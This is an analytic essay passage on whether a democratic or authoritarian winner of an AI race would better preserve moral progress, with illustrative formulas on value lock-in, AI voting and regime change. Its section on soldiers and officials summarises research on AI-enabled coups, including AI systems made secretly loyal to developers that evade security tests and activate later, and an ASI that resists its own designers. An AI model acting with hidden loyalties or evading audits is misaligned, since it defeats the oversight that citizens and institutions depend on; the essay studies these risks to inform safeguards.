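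The finding about organising matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could help people organise. Under that kind of control, new moral ideas might survive, but the people they concern could not campaign for them. For example, philosophers could publish on whether digital minds suffer, because the party has no obvious reason to stop them. But a movement demanding rights for those minds would threaten both public order and the economy. Censorship would therefore do less long-run harm if the missing moral insights are mainly theoretical than if people have to campaign for them.

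Censorship in one country can also affect models built in another. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reports a study in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. A likely cause is state media material in the Chinese text they were trained on.

These studies are weak evidence about a future winner. They tested public products, and a ruler's own AI would not have to refuse anything. Developers can also change a model's values with further training, so the American lean of Chinese models may last only until someone seriously tries to remove it. At most, the results suggest that a state can block chosen subjects without changing a model's general moral outlook. They do not indicate which outlook the Communist Party would choose for a superintelligence.

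### Progress by whose standards?

Anyone who lists examples of moral progress is judging the past by values that the past produced. That would make history look like progress even if it were not. Imagine a society that answers a long list of yes-or-no moral questions, where each answer has a 5% chance of flipping in every generation for no good reason. The expected share of today's answers that people gave t generations ago is

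A(t) = ½ + ½ × 0.9ᵗ

Agreement with present views would be 95% one generation ago, 80% five generations ago and 56% twenty generations ago. People looking back over about 500 years would see views move steadily closer to their own, even though none of the changes had been an improvement.

The same formula implies that people twenty generations from now would share only 56% of today's answers and would disapprove of the present as we disapprove of the past. If moral change is really like this, open debate does not move moral views in any particular direction, and losing it would add nothing to L. Losing it could even lower L for someone who likes present values and thinks an authoritarian winner would preserve them better than a free society would.

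Some past changes in moral views seem to have been more than drift. Opponents of slavery often appealed to principles that slaveholders already professed, such as the equality of all men or the teachings of Christianity. Other changes followed new information, or testimony from people nobody had asked before. Tolerance has also grown too consistently in Western countries since 1981 for random changes to explain the trend, but rising wealth could have produced it without anyone reasoning better.

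If societies with different starting points reached the same conclusions, that would be stronger evidence of progress. In the survey data, values moved apart, though more slowly in the later waves. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would bring everyone together if there is no objective moral truth. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently, and nothing would push them towards the same answer.

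For people who reject objective moral truth, moral progress means getting closer to the values they would hold after careful thought, and those values can differ from person to person. An open society would still be valuable because it lets each of them work out what those values are, but it would need something like moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that each side considers an improvement, to turn their separate conclusions into a good future.

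### Those who cannot argue

Factory farming weakens the case for trusting free debate, because the treatment of animals got worse in rich democracies even as ideas about them improved. The industry grew enormously in these countries during the same decades in which their philosophers developed the modern case against it. OscarD thinks Western countries are more likely than China to extend moral concern to animals, but concedes that American factory farming is awful too and that the West may not be much better.

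Slaves, workers and women could demand better treatment by speaking, writing and striking, but animals and people who have not been born cannot. Digital minds might be able to speak, but their makers could design them never to complain. If such beings make up most of the future's population, the freedom to demand better treatment will not help most of those who need it. Suppose that under either winner, 99% of beings cannot press their own claims and live half as well as they could. The other 1% live perfectly under a democracy and have lives worth nothing under an authoritarian state. L is then only 2%.

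In a democracy, people are free to campaign on behalf of those who have no voice. But persuading one ruler may be quicker than persuading an electorate, because an autocrat who accepts an argument can act on it without waiting for a majority. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's privately owned serfs by decree in 1861, whereas the United States fought a civil war before it abolished slavery. China's Communist government banned arranged marriage and concubinage in 1950, a year after taking power.

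But past authoritarian states could borrow ideas from abroad. Russian reformers read Western European writers, and Marxism came to China from Europe. OscarD observes that moral ideas have tended to reach authoritarian states late, which implies that some did arrive. A state that controlled the whole world would have no other country to borrow from, so the record of authoritarian reform probably makes a permanent authoritarian winner look better than it would be.

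### Advice and persuasion from AI

A ruler with a superintelligent adviser might not need foreign thinkers. The adviser could set out the best objections to the ruler's views and speak for animals or digital minds that cannot speak for themselves. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues for going further and building AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their own priorities in response, partly because AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people and better at making decisions. If the essay is right, a dictator who handed decisions to such AIs might do as well as a democracy that did the same.

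A ruler might not listen to moral advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people rarely behave as if they were deeply ignorant about morality. Mostly they want more of certain things, including power. Many would dislike and ignore what a wiser version of themselves recommended. Even if a patient adviser explained its reasoning, people might not be able to follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

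Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that, if so, people may prefer not to find out what morality requires. A dictator who suspects that it requires giving up power has an especially good reason not to ask. Voters can also avoid unwelcome moral advice, and most already do about meat or charity, but in a democracy other people can still raise the question.

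A LessWrong commenter who replied to MacAskill doubts that this difference will last. The commenter thinks AI-optimised persuasion would probably replace human debate in democracies too, and would break the poorly understood process that has produced moral progress so far. The commenter accepts that dispersed power and competition seem to have helped in the past, but worries that they could now make it easier for moral thinking to go wrong. A sole ruler who cared about moral progress could set up new institutions to protect it, with help from AI.

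The warning about persuasion, unlike that last possibility, doesn't depend on getting an unusually wise ruler. In the earlier illustration, suppose that AI persuasion cut a democracy's chance of adopting each insight from 80% to 72%, while the authoritarian state's stayed at 70%. With ten insights needed, the democracy's chance of adopting them all would fall from 11% to less than 4%. L would therefore fall from 74% to 25%, even though the authoritarian future would be no better than before.

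## Could a democracy also fix the majority's present values in place?

AI persuasion could slow a democracy's moral learning, and voters could deliberately end that learning by making their present values permanent. Writers on the long-term future call this *lock-in*, an event after which some feature of civilisation, such as its ruling values, is very unlikely to change. The technology would work as well for an elected government as for a dictator. L therefore depends partly on how likely a democratic winner is to keep its values open to revision.

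### How values could become permanent

People have always lost control of the future because they died, could not choose what the next generation believed, and had to leave their institutions to others. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could make institutions reliable enough to last indefinitely.

MacAskill's essay on path-dependence for Forethought describes how a dominant power could fix its values in place. It writes a constitution of any length and complexity, then trains an AI to understand and aim to enforce it. It designs all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the constitutional AI. It stores copies of that AI in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Because the enforcing AIs keep learning and their goals might drift, the government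 periodically reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

The AI would enforce the constitution in the same way whether a dictator decreed it or voters approved it in a referendum.

Longer lives would also make values more persistent. Suppose 60% of adults hold some view, nobody ever changes their mind, and only 40% of each new generation agrees. The view loses its majority once new voters make up half of the electorate. If the old voters never die and always outnumber the new ones, the view keeps its majority forever. People do change their minds, so long lives alone would slow moral change without stopping it. But people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs. MacAskill worries that social pressure could lead ordinary citizens, not only zealots, to make themselves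 permanently unable to accept views that their community finds abhorrent.

New minds could bring new moral ideas, but only if their makers leave them some freedom to disagree. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morality. Even without a dictator, a society could lose this source of progress if parents and companies can choose the preferences of every new being.

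### How voters could do it without a coup

A majority could make its values permanent through ordinary votes, each of which might look like a sensible precaution. Voters might first require all military AIs to obey the constitution, so that no president can use them to seize power. They might then add popular principles to the constitution, including a rule that only humans can have rights. Later they might require every new AI to share the country's basic values, because otherwise a rich extremist could manufacture millions of supporters. If medicine had also stopped ageing, any amendment would need votes from people who had approved the existing constitution and from AIs designed to approve of it.

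Nobody has to plan this from the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its position for only ten years, but uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible to reach. He suggests the American founders may have reached it. If the United States wins the race and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, some of the founders' values could last as long as civilisation does.

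Voters could have good motives for fixing their values in place. As MacAskill observes, leaving values open can seem reckless to anyone who fears that fascists might take over later. Citizens of a democracy that had just beaten an authoritarian rival to superintelligence would probably feel that fear strongly.

Some permanent rules would do little harm. A permanent ban on torture, for example, would prevent hardly any future that people would want after careful thought. The damage would come from permanent rules on questions that most voters get wrong.

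### Animals and digital minds

Present majorities dislike cruelty to farm animals but tolerate the industry that causes much of it. In the European Commission's 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of respondents wanted their country to protect farm animals better. But in 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to phase out intensive livestock farming over 25 years. A similar share of Californians voted in 2018 for a much smaller change, giving hens, pigs and calves more space. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan. If animal suffering matters nearly as much as human suffering, a constitution that made this compromise permanent would preserve an enormous wrong.

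Opinion on digital minds is harder to summarise. In a 2023 survey of US adults by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to feel. Only 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on developing it. Permanently refusing rights to digital minds could be a serious mistake if people built them anyway, because owners would be free to mistreat them. A permanent ban could also be a serious mistake, because the future might otherwise have contained vast numbers of happy digital minds.

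In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they can multiply faster than humans, survive in more environments and travel more easily between stars. A permanent decision about their rights would therefore affect nearly everyone who ever lives. He also doubts digital beings would get a fair hearing, since companies that want to keep owning AIs have a reason to train them not to ask for rights.

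Technology could improve the majority's behaviour towards animals even if its principles never improved. Many people who eat factory-farmed meat might give it up if a substitute were as cheap and tasted as good. But doing right by digital minds would probably become more expensive over time, because an economy that ran on unpaid AI labour would have much more to lose from granting AIs rights than today's economy does.

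### What openness is worth

Suppose that a majority's fixed values would achieve 15% of the value of the best feasible future, a ruler's fixed values 10%, and open reflection 40%. If q is the chance that a democratic winner stays open, then

V_D = 40q + 15(1 − q) = 15 + 25q

in percentage points, while V_A stays at 10%. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Chance that the democracy stays open | V_D | L | Points of the best feasible future lost |
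|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 71% | 25 |
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 20 |
| 40% | 25% | 60% | 15 |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 10 |

L falls fairly slowly, from 71% to 50%, because open reflection is worth four times as much as the ruler's values, so even a small chance of it is valuable. The loss in points falls much faster, from 25 to 10. In the last row, raising the democracy's chance of staying open from 20% to 80% would gain 15 points, more than the 10 points that depend on who wins. Someone who thinks democracies are likely to fix their values in place should therefore care more about preventing that than about which side wins, unless openness is much harder to influence than the outcome of the race.

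The 40% figure is far more optimistic than MacAskill's own estimates, but dividing all three values by four would not change any L in the table.

The result is more sensitive to the assumption that a ruler never allows open reflection. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power or reflect seriously. If the ruler had a one in three chance of allowing open reflection, V_A would be 20%, and L would be 43% in the first row and zero in the last. A majority's fixed values could also be worth less than a ruler's, for example if the majority permanently banned the activities that matter most. If the ruler never allows open reflection and the democracy has a 20% chance of staying open, L reaches zero when the majority's fixed values are worth only 2.5%.

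### Why a democracy might correct itself

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for governing the far future, and that people who worry about lock-in underrate them. In Forethought's podcast episode about the paper, also titled *Liberalism Forever*, they treat this view as a null hypothesis, to be kept unless someone shows that AI would break the usual arguments for liberal institutions.

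One of those arguments is that democracies correct their errors. Voters can remove a government without bloodshed when things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they expect to win another time. Democracies can also change their own voting systems and constitutions. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct errors will matter more in future, because people will know less about which policies will work, and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for much longer.

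Democracies also help people with different values compromise. Elections and legislatures give many groups some influence, and rights protect the groups that lose. Goldstein and Salib expect compromise to become more valuable as AIs and enhanced humans bring a wider range of goals and as conflict becomes more destructive.

They also answer MacAskill's worry that people will avoid moral truths they don't want to hear. Someone who retreats to the desert can escape unwelcome arguments but may die there without passing on any beliefs, while a preacher who talks to everyone wins followers but risks being persuaded. Isolation therefore makes it harder for people to spread their beliefs, and moral views should improve over time if open discussion favours true ideas over merely catchy ones.

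Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrial capitalism put pressure on wages and concentrated wealth, but wrongly concluded that it had to end in crisis. Liberal societies responded with welfare states and laws against monopoly, in ways nobody could have planned. Their comparison is a reasonable warning against assuming that institutions will stay the same while technology changes. It is weaker evidence that societies will avoid permanent mistakes, because those that responded to industrialisation had decades to experiment and no machine that could stop them from changing course.

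Goldstein and Salib respond directly to *AGI and Lock-in*, arguing that its case requires a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib also see no reason why groups with different values would give an AI permanent power when they can already make contracts and pass laws that bind them less tightly.

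This reply is much weaker when applied to L, which assumes that one state or coalition has already won. No foreign rival could punish such a winner for refusing to learn. Competition between parties, companies and regions inside the winner could still put some pressure on it to learn, if it kept power divided at home.

The error-correction argument also works best for errors that harm voters themselves. Voters hurt by a recession can vote against the government at the next election. A pig's suffering does not affect them in that way, so an electorate can correct its economic mistakes every few years and still let factory farming continue for generations.

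Goldstein and Salib do not think their case depends on moral progress. Markets can satisfy people's preferences even if everyone is selfish, so a society with fixed values might still do very well. They concede that lock-in is more worrying if welfare consists of objective goods, such as pleasure or friendship, rather than getting what one wants. It is also more worrying if designers can choose what new beings want, because a market could then satisfy every preference in a society that had gone badly wrong.

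### Should AIs vote?

The vote would let AIs punish governments that mistreated them, and Goldstein and Salib favour extending it to AIs that have values of their own. But AIs are easy to copy. If a million AIs could vote and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber 250 million human voters after eight years. If the AIs' makers could also choose their opinions, whoever bought the most computing power would win elections.

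Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. A democracy could deny the vote to AIs that merely do what their owners want, cap the share of votes that AIs hold, or limit how fast they reproduce. It could require random variation in the political views of new AIs, or require their makers to give them basic liberal values. Goldstein and Salib think many such rules would have to go into the constitution, where an ordinary majority could not change them.

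So the liberal solution may need some lock-in. A permanent cap on AI votes would preserve the present majority's judgement that humans should keep control, even if later generations came to think it unjust. Having no cap would be just as hard to reverse, since AIs with most of the votes would be unlikely to vote themselves back into a minority. A low cap that rises gradually would at least let people observe how AIs vote before giving them more power.

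### Viatopia and the long reflection

Some longtermists want more than ordinary democratic politics before humanity makes irreversible choices. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which society is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be. MacAskill has suggested it could be worth spending many centuries on this. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he introduces the more general idea of *viatopia*, a society well placed to reach a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. A viatopia might have material abundance, little risk of catastrophe, many options still open, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. The long reflection is one form it could take.

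Goldstein and Salib call these proposals "faint-hearted" liberalism because they sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. Their argument starts from a formal definition of a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could end democracy for a 20% chance of a future worth 50% of the best feasible one, while preserving democracy would guarantee a future worth 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it offers the only chance of reaching the threshold. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option a believer in viatopia should choose.

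Goldstein and Salib object that economic growth would transform society during a long reflection. Even at 3% a year, an economy grows about 360-fold in two centuries. A government that wanted to finish reflecting before such changes arrived would have to prevent them, perhaps by banning space settlement and further AI development. Goldstein and Salib also ask what supporters of the reflection are adding if it is just the debate that free societies already have.

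An AI might do the reflecting in an hour, but society would still have to decide what to do with its conclusions. Forcing people to obey them would be illiberal. If the AI could only argue for them in public like anyone else, it might persuade few people.

The threshold objection is fairly easy to answer, because a definition of viatopia is not a rule for choosing between gambles. Someone who wants the most expected value will take the guaranteed 45%. MacAskill's other views also count against the coup. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), he argues that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting, and that power should be widely distributed.

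On growth, the likely reply is that a society can postpone a few irreversible decisions without restricting anything else. MacAskill suggests delaying space settlement, possibly through an agreement that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. Liberals already accept some limits of this kind. Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that concern for future people's freedom plausibly justifies some restrictions on people alive now, for example to limit climate change.

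The burden of the restrictions would depend on how fast the economy grows. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If output rises in line with energy use, an economy growing at 3% a year would take about 700 years to grow a billionfold, so a ban on claiming other star systems would barely limit it for centuries. An economy that doubled every six months, a rate MacAskill discusses, would grow that much in 15 years. After that, somebody would have to hold back people who wanted to leave, and whoever had the power to do so everywhere might not give it up when the period of reflection was supposed to end. Goldstein and Salib's practical worry therefore still holds, even though their example about thresholds fails.

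MacAskill's reply, in the interview with Wiblin, is to lock in a process of deliberation rather than an outcome, as the convention that wrote the US Constitution did. But the convention also locked in some outcomes. It forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. It also gave each state an equal vote in the Senate, which no amendment can take away without that state's consent. Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day it could, when the first restriction expired, but the second is still in force.

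### Laws that expire

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living and one generation cannot bind the next. He used a French table of deaths by age to calculate that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can protect a bad law that most people no longer want.

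Jefferson and Madison both accepted 19 years as the length of a generation, according to Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025), but Madison was sceptical of Jefferson's doctrine. He replied that it was not "in all respects compatible with the course of human affairs" (reprinted in *Jefferson: Political Writings*, 1999). He feared that a constitution with an end date could leave a country without a government, and pointed out that later generations benefit from some of the debts they inherit.

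Jefferson's rule also depends on people dying. On his reasoning, a law loses its authority when most of the adults who could have agreed to it are dead, so in a society without ageing it might never lapse. A fixed date avoids this problem, but digital minds that thought a thousand times faster than humans would experience 20,000 years under a 20-year law. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed, and suggests that the limit could be an amount of computation instead of a number of years. He thinks temporary rules make most sense where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with AI rights, the ownership of space and the control of any national or international project to build AGI.

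MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The permanent agreements took effect four years after that. He thinks the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, but the Americans wanted partners, and a state that had already won the AI race might not need any. Other countries would have to secure an expiry clause while they still had bargaining power. Four years of negotiation could also be far too slow during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

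Lawmakers can also renew a temporary law or make it permanent. The US Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew them. An end date is only useful if voters or legislators have a real chance of refusing renewal. If that chance is 10% every 20 years, a law has about a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals. If immortal voters and designed minds cut the chance of refusal to 0.1%, the law's chance of surviving rises to 99%.

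An expiry date is a good safeguard for laws that bind later generations, but a poor one for laws that prevent irreversible acts or protect those who cannot vote. If a law making AIs property expired, people would have to argue the question again. But if a ban on claiming distant galaxies expired, the first settlers might take them and be impossible to remove. If a law protecting digital minds expired, their owners could mistreat them without anyone having to vote for it. It would be safer to keep laws of the second kind in force until a new decision replaced them, but require a public debate and vote at fixed intervals.

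The constitutional AI could enforce this requirement as strictly as any other, for example by refusing to carry out a law past its end date or rejecting any amendment that abolished future reviews. A democracy would then be using the tools that make lock-in possible to keep its values open to revision, but voters would have to choose this before they used the same tools to make their own opinions permanent.

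## Would a democratic winner stay democratic?

Voters can keep a society's values open to revision only while they have power. The Roman Republic destroyed its last great rival, Carthage, in 146 BC, and by 27 BC it had an emperor. Conquest had given its generals armies loyal to them rather than to the state. A democracy that won the AI race could also lose its democratic constitution afterward, and an authoritarian winner could in principle adopt one. L compares the whole futures that follow each victory, so it depends on whether the winning regime lasts.

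### Why rulers have needed their citizens

Ben Garfinkel's *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites resist giving up power to people who may want to take their wealth. In their account, elites accept democracy when they fear revolt more than they fear what voters would do.

Industrialisation changed both fears. Farmers could easily divide up an aristocrat's land, so demands for land reform were a constant threat. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also gain from some of what voters want, such as schools that produce skilled workers. Refusing reform became more dangerous because workers lived close together in cities, could stop production by striking, and filled the mass armies that governments relied on.

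Garfinkel expects full automation to undo much of what now favors democracy. Strikes and resistance to conscription would achieve nothing once machines did the work and the fighting, and revolt would be less of a threat if machines could also suppress protests. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy. Many people would live on welfare payments while others lived on investments, so voters could demand far more redistribution without disrupting production. Educating the public would also no longer make anyone richer.

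In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) likewise argues that modern democracy arose from unusual conditions that may not last. But Garfinkel admits that the economic theory leaves out culture and cannot explain many cases. India, for example, became a democracy while most of its people still farmed. The theory is also better at explaining why elites grant democracy than how they would abolish it. Even an elite that no longer needs its citizens has to get rid of elections, and elites have always needed help to do that.

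### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Members of parliament voted to lift it within hours, and many of the soldiers sent to the parliament building had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Coups often fail this way because they need the cooperation of many people who can hesitate or refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, that AI could remove this safeguard. A political or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Developers could also make a system secretly loyal to themselves, in a way that security tests would miss and that would take effect only after the armed forces had adopted it. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most powerful AI to themselves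 and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to take over.

The first of these routes could begin legally. An elected president usually commands the armed forces, so an AI army that simply follows the chain of command follows the president. Human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and an AI army would have to be designed to do the same. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend setting rules that require this, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and sharing advanced AI among several institutions. A race makes all three harder, because a government may move faster by merging its country's AI projects into one secret programme, and very few people would then know what the AI can do or whom it obeys.

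*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) goes further, arguing that artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far surpass humans, would by default lead to a de facto global dictatorship, whichever country built it. In its example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first ASI and the head of the project decides to seize power. The ASI defeats any troops the president sends to capture the data centres, and DARPA can refuse if Congress orders it to hand over the system. Coups and permanent dictatorships belong in L because, according to a follow-up, *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, they remain risks even if AI does what its developers intend.

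One commenter replied that DARPA's staff would probably hand the system to the government, and that officials would step in before it became so powerful. The commenter pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did not take over the country. But Oppenheimer needed aircrews, engineers and guards to use the bomb, so we can infer little from his restraint about someone who could use a weapon without help. The commenter, who is not American, also worried that over 95% of humanity would have no say in what followed.

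Others expected several ASIs, which might police one another. This could happen even if one country wins outright, because its government, courts and companies could each control separate systems. The DARPA example assumes a single controller. It shows that such a controller could end democracy, but not how likely anyone is to gain sole control and use it that way.

The post suggests two ways a democratic winner might stay democratic. In one, AI improves slowly, many people control each generation, and no new generation can overpower all the copies of the last. According to the post, this is unlikely because frontier systems are expensive to run and spreading them widely makes misuse easier. In the other, the ASI itself refuses orders that violate people's liberties. The developers would have to build in this refusal while others could still oversee them, perhaps under laws that made the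 training process public. They could not easily correct a mistake afterwards, since an AI that protects democracy against everyone must also resist its designers. It might also block a better form of government that nobody has thought of yet.

### What voters could still do

Goldstein and Salib doubt that people without jobs would lose their political influence. They argue that voters do not want to starve, so they would elect governments that taxed AI and shared out the proceeds. People who received that money would still be the economy's main customers, so it would still serve them. Politicians would also have a reason to please the public. Private favours can secure the support of a few generals, but public services are a cheaper way to win millions of votes.

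Pessimists often compare an automated country to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Goldstein and Salib reply that the classic oil state owns the oil, sells it abroad and needs only a few people to extract it. A democracy that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could threaten to shut down production. If a single company owned all the AI, voters could elect politicians who promised to take its wealth. Norway also shows that a country with a great deal of oil can have a responsive government.

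These replies work best if ownership is spread widely or votes still count. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that democratic politics could look very different if the government owned one dominant AI. The winner of an AI race could easily end up in that position, and would then resemble a Gulf monarchy more than a country that taxes thousands of firms. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it could not replace its police and army with oil. Goldstein and Salib also say that taking the vote away from people who have it requires either broad consent or a coup, but that protection is weaker if AI makes coups much easier.

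They suggest that technology could make powerful weapons cheap, which might give citizens new ways to threaten their rulers, or that AIs with goals of their own might demand a share of wealth and power. Either could force a ruler to bargain, but a state that had already won decisive control would have strong reasons to confiscate the weapons and build AIs that made no demands.

### Garfinkel's forecast

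States have existed for about 5,000 years, and Garfinkel notes that nearly all of them were dictatorships until about two centuries ago. Trends that have lasted two centuries often reverse. Some ancient Greek states were close to democratic for a couple of hundred years before the practice died out, and European witch-hunting rose and collapsed between about 1500 and the early 1700s. But Christianity, Islam and the state have lasted far longer.

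Garfinkel combined this record with the argument about automation and estimated a roughly 4 in 5 chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years than today, assuming that people still exist and largely govern themselves. A commenter preferred to stay closer to 50% until someone had checked how often trends that lasted two centuries went on to last much longer. Garfinkel welcomed the idea of a database of such trends and warned readers not to take the 4 in 5 too seriously.

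Garfinkel considered the forecast bad news for future people, but was unsure how bad. Massacres and famines have been much more common under dictators, and he expected governments that answer to their people to keep treating them better. He did not predict a dystopia, since the average resident of Hanoi does not feel that life there is a catastrophe, and growing wealth could improve lives even as politics got worse. But he also expected lasting decisions to reflect fewer people's values in a less democratic world, and thought the average dictator had worse values than the average person. His view gives some reason to expect tolerable lives under a lasting autocracy, but such a future could still achieve much less than was possible.

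### Democracies in decline

Recent figures suggest the trend may already be reversing. Nord and colleagues report that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. They find 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more so. Freedom House's separate index shows freedom declining in 54 countries and improving in 35 in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Freedom House's Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide*.

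Of the 44 declining countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. That share could rise, because eight of the 13 that are still democracies joined the list only in the last two years. It could also overstate the danger, because countries that recover leave the list, as South Korea did. The share covers only democracies already in decline, so it doesn't measure the chance that a typical democracy will fail.

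The United States is the most relevant case. Its V-Dem score was 0.79 in 2023 and has since fallen to 0.57, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st in 2025 alone. Hungary took more than four years to decline that far under Viktor Orbán, and India and Turkey took about a decade. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, its lowest level in over a century, while the score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when they take place, so the 2025 figures still rely on the 2024 vote, which it considered free and fair.

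The decline in Congress's score matters most for AI because Congress would have to find out whom the government's AI systems obeyed. V-Dem's experts now think Congress is unlikely to investigate even ordinary misconduct by the executive. Two bad years are still weak evidence of how the country will be governed a century from now. Brazil and Poland both began to recover after voters removed the governments responsible for their decline, but this can happen only where the government can lose an election and has to leave office when it does.

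### Could an authoritarian winner open up?

The same data are only limited grounds for hope that autocracies will democratize. Of the 18 countries becoming more democratic, ten started as autocracies, and seven of those are now democracies. But five of the seven (Fiji, The Gambia, Montenegro, Seychelles and Timor-Leste) are very small, and the other two, Bolivia and Mauritius, were recovering from recent breakdowns of democracy. The 70% success rate also leaves out the many autocracies that never began to open up, and countries such as Tunisia whose improvement has ended.

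Many democratic openings do not last. Myanmar liberalised in the 2010s, but the army took back full control in 2021. Indonesia became a democracy after President Suharto fell in 1998, but V-Dem has classified it as an autocracy again since 2024. Zambia regained democracy after an election in 2021 but had lost it again by 2025. Of the 20 countries now becoming less democratic after a recent improvement, 14 had been democracies at some point in the process, and only four of them still are.

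The causes of past openings are even more discouraging. Suharto resigned during an economic crisis and mass protests. The Gambia's ruler lost an election in 2016 and left only after neighbouring states sent troops. A regime that won the AI race would have no powerful neighbours and could probably prevent economic crises and protests.

Taiwan is a better precedent, because its ruling party lifted martial law in 1987 while it was still strong. It won the first direct presidential election in 1996 and held the presidency until 2000. But the party relied on American protection and had good reason to think it could win elections. In Spain, democracy returned after General Franco died in 1975, with help from the king he had chosen to succeed him. Democracy could not return this way if rulers stopped dying or left power to AI copies of themselves.

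OscarD tentatively expects that a more secure ruler would tolerate more speech. But free elections could remove even a ruler whose regime was otherwise secure, so an authoritarian winner might become much less repressive without ever becoming democratic.

### Correcting L for changes of regime

Let a future of lasting democracy be worth 1 and a future of lasting autocracy be worth a. Let q be the chance that a democratic winner ends up as a lasting democracy, and s the chance that an authoritarian winner does. Then

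V_D = q + (1 − q)a

V_A = s + (1 − s)a

and substituting these into L = 1 − V_A/V_D gives

L = (q − s)(1 − a) / (q + (1 − q)a)

If regimes never change, q is 1, s is 0 and L is 1 − a. In the table, a is 0.3, and all the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance a democratic winner stays democratic (q) | Chance an authoritarian winner becomes democratic (s) | V_D | V_A | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 70% |
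| 90% | 10% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 60% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.37 | 49% |
| 25% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.44 | 7% |

In the third row, L is 49%, whereas assuming that regimes never change would give 70%. In the last row, L is almost zero because q and s are nearly equal. A lasting autocracy is still 70% worse than a lasting democracy in that case, but most of the value is lost whoever wins.

Garfinkel's forecast can give a rough value for q, although he did not use it this way. If one state ruled the whole world, either everybody or nobody would live in a democracy, so his 4 in 5 chance of decline would mean a 20% chance that democracy lasts. If democracies win 80% of the time and s is 10%, then 0.8q + 0.02 = 0.2, so q is 22.5% and L is about 19%. But Garfinkel was forecasting for a world that might still have many independent states, and he might give a different figure for a single winner.

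The values of q and s also depend on how soon regimes become permanent. Suppose that, until then, a democracy has a 0.5% chance of breaking down each year and an autocracy has a 1% chance of becoming democratic. After t years, the gap between q and s is 0.985ᵗ. With a still at 0.3, the result is:

| Years until the regime becomes permanent | q | s | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 20 | 91% | 17% | 55% |
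| 100 | 74% | 52% | 19% |
| 300 | 67% | 66% | 1% |

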